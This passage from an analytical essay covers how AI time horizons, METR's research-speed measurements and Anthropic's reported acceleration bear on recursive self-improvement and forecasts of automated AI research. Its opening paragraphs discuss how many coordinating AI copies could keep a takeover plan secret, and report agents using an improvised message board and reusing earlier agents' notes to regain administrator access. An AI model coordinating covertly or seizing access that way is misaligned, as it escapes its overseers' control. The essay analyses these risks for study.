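Adding copies can make secrecy harder. If each copy has a 0.1% chance per month of giving the plan away, ten copies have a 1% chance of exposure each month and 1,000 copies have a 63% chance. Copies that coordinate also leave messages that others can find. The agents in the July incident left a large record, but a record helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board but saw no need to stop the test.

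Limits on how long individual agents run are less reassuring when later agents can continue the work of earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. A plan could therefore outlast every agent that worked on it, as long as each new agent could understand and trust the notes from earlier ones.

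If a million copies of an AI work together, a short horizon is therefore reassuring only if their plan contains a long part that they can't divide up or hand over from one copy to another. Managing a deception for months might be such a part, if it involves details that notes can't capture.

### How (t,n) might be measured

Ngo defines a (t,n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together for time t. This takes account of teams, but testing it directly is expensive. At $75 an hour, 200 specialists working for a month would cost about $2.5 million for one attempt at one task.

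Researchers could start with groups of one, four and 16 people, give each group either a day or a week, and ask judges to compare the results with an AI's without knowing which is which. One attempt at each of the six combinations would cost about $76,000 per task. The tasks should include some that divide well, such as finding flaws in a large program, and some that don't, such as tracing a single obscure fault. If 16 people do no better than one on a task, that task can't be used to test whether an AI can outdo a team.

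A relay experiment would measure more directly how well a long project can be divided. Each person works on the project for a fixed time, perhaps eight hours, then leaves notes for a successor and never returns. Researchers would lengthen the shifts until the relay succeeds about as often as one person who stays throughout. The shortest shift that achieves this is an estimate of the horizon an agent needs for that project. Total labour would need a limit, say ten times what one person needs, because a relay that uses far more labour isn't a useful comparison.

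Running the same relay with agents would show whether they hand work over better or worse than people do. Agents can read long notes much faster than people, but in the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, they often ignored evidence they already had.

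## Time horizons on AI research

AI companies already divide some of their research among agents, and that research produces better agents. Suppose agents help a company finish its next model in nine months instead of twelve. If the new model is better at research, the one after it might take only six. This is how recursive self-improvement would begin. An AI that could never carry out a takeover might therefore help build one that could, and the second might follow quickly.

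### Why METR timed research engineering first

People outside the company might notice faster progress too late. In a post proposing a new measure of research ability, METR (2026) calls growth in capability scores a lagging measure, because nobody can observe an improvement until a model has it. Outsiders wait longer, since they can usually test only released models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a company makes two years of progress in one year and keeps a model private for six months, outsiders are behind by what used to be a year of progress.

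Testing whether AI can do the research itself gives an earlier warning. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls METR's time horizon his favourite benchmark because it focuses on coding and AI research, the skills most relevant to starting such a feedback loop. Research engineering, which includes writing and speeding up the programs that train models, is also easy to score because a computer can measure how fast a program runs.

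METR's first major test of this kind was RE-Bench, published in 2024. Its seven tasks later became part of METR's time-horizon set. Human experts and agents worked on the same problems, and each attempt earned a score that could keep rising with more work. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had more time.

METR explains this crossover with a model of apple picking. An agent quickly takes all the apples it can reach and then finds almost nothing, while a person picks more slowly but can reach higher branches. The model also explains why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, since the first run has already taken the apples within reach.

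RE-Bench is now mainly of historical interest, because its agents date from 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* describes later results collected by Jack Clark of Anthropic. In one of the company's internal tests, models have to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 the average speedup had reached 52 times. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. We can't convert the 52-fold speedup into hours of human work without knowing how long people would need to achieve it, if they could.

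Other results are more mixed. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well models can refine other models, the best systems reached about half the human score. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon.

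### What agents achieve for $10,000

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring research ability in money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. If A(x) is the agent's improvement for x dollars and H(x) is the person's, it is the budget at which

A(x) = H(x).

The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. The budget can include the cost of running experiments, which is not included in a time horizon.

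METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. Two of the most active contributors estimated that six of their improvements took an average of 24 hours each. Together the six made training 9.8% faster. METR settled on a rough figure of 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

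METR then let six models work on the program alone, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, $3,300. A person would achieve a speed-up of about 1.3% with that much money. Opus 4.8 ended its run with a speed-up of about 1.5%, whereas a person would have achieved about 4% with the full $10,000. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were timing noise.

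The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models switch order in the first row. METR's estimate of the human cost also leaves out much of the thinking that contributors did between projects, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. The true human cost may therefore be higher, which would make the agents look better.

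At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of a researcher's time. That is in the same range as the best time horizons on METR's software tasks, but it measures something different. The agents had to improve a program that people had been improving for nearly two years, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR calls the conversion to hours awkward for that reason.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5 for finding a better way to load the training data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of which made small changes to a few settings.

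METR concluded that agents working alone had hardly affected progress on NanoGPT. That result is already dated, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the models tested did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The experiment also did not include people working with AI, which is how most research is now done. A sufficiently good agent would have no expenditure horizon, because a person would not be the better choice at any budget. METR says that if this held across all of the most advanced AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

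### Everyday research at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's internal records cover a much wider range of work. Agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled to 46% between March and October 2026, and it rose even faster on longer tasks. But TechRadar notes that agents' work can look finished and still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, and that agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments.

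OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily anyway. The median researcher spent $2,400 a day on coding agents in October, up from $1,500 in September. By comparison, a researcher's own eight-hour day costs $1,200 at METR's assumed wage. Researchers at the 90th percentile spent $23,000 a day. Some of the rise in success rates may therefore have come from paying for more attempts or longer runs, in addition to better models.

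In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that AI's performance on real work is falling ever further behind its performance on benchmarks. In addition to the 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google, he points out that the original *AI 2027* scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, overestimated by more than 100-fold the length of real tasks that AI can do. He thinks benchmarks overstate progress because their designers select tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong.

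A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow more slowly than those on the benchmark. If they doubled only every eight months, the gap would grow to about 93-fold in a year, and a forecast based on METR's chart would become less accurate every month.

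The gap may not be widening this fast. Naam's comparison covers a short period, and researchers may be giving agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. His claim about the size of the gap is better supported, because a change in the mix of tasks couldn't easily explain a gap this large. But a short horizon on unaided work doesn't show that AI contributes little to research, because people can correct its mistakes and choose which results to keep.

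### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR looked for that contribution directly at Anthropic, where its staff studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to the published report, which Zvi quotes, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

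METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI assistance as a cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that some promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

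The employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company.

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a lower figure, with progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and his figure allows for the one-off jump in ability that such a run usually brings. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. That is a fair description of METR's reasoning, but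 outsiders can still check only the part that Ord disputes.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. METR cautioned, according to Infobae, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a bigger change. OpenAI's internal index shows no comparable acceleration. It rose by 16.4 points in the year after August 2025, while Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, so the comparison is rough. Naam writes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR ruled out only training compute with confidence, so spending on experiments and staff could still have contributed.

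Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models.

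The report strengthens the worry that outside measurements come too late. Zvi writes that results from the public models alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The stronger case for acceleration depended on the internal models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 when it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

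### Faster research without whole projects

People still direct the research at Anthropic. Staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting researchers. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year.

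A company can double its pace before AI can do a long research project alone. Suppose a researcher spends 400 hours on a project, half on pieces of under four hours that are easy to check, such as writing a script or starting a training run, and half on choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results. If agents take over half of the short pieces, the researcher finishes in 300 hours, a third faster. If they take over all of them, the researcher finishes in 200 hours, twice as fast. This doesn't require agents with a time horizon much longer than four hours. The actual speedup would be somewhat smaller because the researcher would spend some time checking the agents' work.

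A tenfold speed-up is much harder. It would leave the researcher only 40 of the project's 400 hours, so AI would have to do the other 360 hours of work, including at least 160 hours of judgement. The time horizon is thus a poor guide to when AI will double the speed of research, but it may still be some guide to a tenfold speed-up, the precursor METR looked for in 2025.

Automating short tasks could be enough to reach Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one. In August the company reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from its private data that the factor was 1.97, just below the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models.

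The threshold also changes what counts as evidence of safety. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and did not think the company's report adequately supported it. Even good evidence that AI can't do a whole research project would not show how much it speeds up human researchers.

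Several estimates of that speed-up now exist, but they measure different things:

| Estimate for Anthropic | What is faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Employees using Mythos Preview | Their own work, by their own account | About 4 times |
| Employees using the best internal model, October 2026 | Their own work, by their own account | About 12 times |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | The work of the staff | About 1.55 times |
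| Kwa, July 2026 | A researcher's total output | More than 2 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Benchmark progress | 1.9 times |

The third row comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which calls its estimate a low-confidence guess. The fourth comes from METR's Thomas Kwa (2026), who started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time on code and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would only double the amount they could merge, because it would only double their time for the other work. An eightfold rise means that the other work limited them less than this assumes, that coding had taken up at least seven eighths of their time, or that much of the new code is less useful.

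Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and all his models then give a more than twofold speed-up. Others at METR disagree. A reply to Kwa describes a case that his assumption would miss. The writer's team can test more product ideas than before, but good ideas turn up about as often, so the extra code mostly makes testing easier.

### Compute for experiments

A researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for processors to run an experiment. Suppose that the speed of progress depends equally on research labour L and on compute for experiments C, so that

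speed = L^½ · C^½.

If compute stays the same, doubling labour raises the speed by only 41%. METR estimates that AI raised Anthropic's speed from about 1.2 to 1.9, a factor of 1.6. Under this formula, AI must have multiplied the company's research labour by about 2.6. With Ord's figure of 1.4 and the same 80% attributed to AI, the labour multiplier would be about 1.7, close to Redwood Research's estimate for April.

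The two NanoGPT contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that researchers working on the most advanced models may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can tell accurately whether a new method works. More agents could propose more methods, but the company could afford to try only a few at full scale.

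Small experiments can substitute for large ones if their results hold at larger scale. One example from the speedrun is the optimizer Muon (a method of adjusting a model's parameters during training), which is now widely used. Testing an idea that fails at larger scale wastes expensive compute, so choosing ideas well matters more when compute is scarce.

### Research judgement

Choosing which ideas to try is the part of research that people are most reluctant to leave to AI. NanoGPT contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One contributor worked for about 20 hours before finding a promising signal for a single record. Carrying out an idea that worked was usually quick, and in one late case took ten minutes.

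Agents save little of this time if they only carry out ideas that people have chosen, but a great deal if they can also test ideas with little effort, because a researcher can then try ten without knowing which is good. This depends on recognising success, which is easy for a faster training run but may take months for a new research direction.

Clark acknowledges that AI systems have not produced anything comparable to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which is some evidence that they are still weak at coming up with original ideas. But he describes most AI research as ordinary engineering, such as scaling up, debugging and adjusting parameters. A company could make fast progress this way for years without an AI that has original ideas, if there are enough small improvements left to find.

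METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

### When the loop speeds itself up

A speed-up of two doesn't by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. That depends on whether each improvement helps research by more than the next improvement gets harder. METR uses a standard economic model in which A is the efficiency of AI training and R is the amount of research:

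growth rate of A = R · A^(−β).

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is zero, each 1% gain takes the same amount of research. Suppose better AI also does more research, so that R grows in proportion to A^λ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the work.

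Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months:

| λ − β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 6.4 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 18.2 months |

In the first row, the doublings become so short that infinitely many would fit into about 64 months. In reality, something such as compute, data or ideas would run out first.

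METR's NanoGPT estimates suggest that β was close to zero, because the labour needed for each 1% reduction in training time hardly changed as that time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of labour come from two interviews and the judgements of a language model. Nor is there a good measurement of λ. METR's investigation shows that AI now adds a good deal to research at one company, but one change of pace isn't enough to estimate how much each further improvement will add. A shortage of compute would lower λ, because extra research labour would then produce fewer useful experiments.

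### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project connect time horizons to this loop through a milestone called the automated coder. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters estimate the time horizon an automated coder would have on METR's coding tasks. According to an August update, their model uses this estimate to set how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder requires. The model then estimates when a developer will have that much.

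In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He lowered the time horizon he required of it from three years to one, and the team switched to METR's newer task set. If Cotra is right that long software projects divide into pieces of a few weeks, an automated coder may well not need a three-year horizon. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling is about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his date.

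The assumed growth matters more than the requirement. The following dates start from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and a first doubling of about four months, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. This is simpler than the AI Futures model:

| How doubling times change | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | February 2028 | May 2028 |
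| All doublings take four months | September 2028 | March 2029 |
| Each doubling is 10% longer than the last | July 2029 | July 2030 |

Requiring three-year tasks instead of one-year tasks delays the date by three months if doubling times shorten, and by a year if they lengthen. Todd notes that many people expect doubling times to shorten, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also be able to do so over several months. If the requirement is 80% success instead of 50%, Mythos Preview starts from about four hours, and every date in the middle row comes eight months later.

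The AI Futures Project's published dates have moved both earlier and later. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that Kokotajlo's own date was then around 2030.

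METR's findings at Anthropic challenged that expectation. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given such rapid acceleration only about a 4% chance. In November 2026 all the project's forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research entirely, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at around 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

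The forecasters named METR's report as their biggest reason for the change. A measured speed-up in research therefore moved their dates more than any new time horizon did, and the new dates depend on evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.
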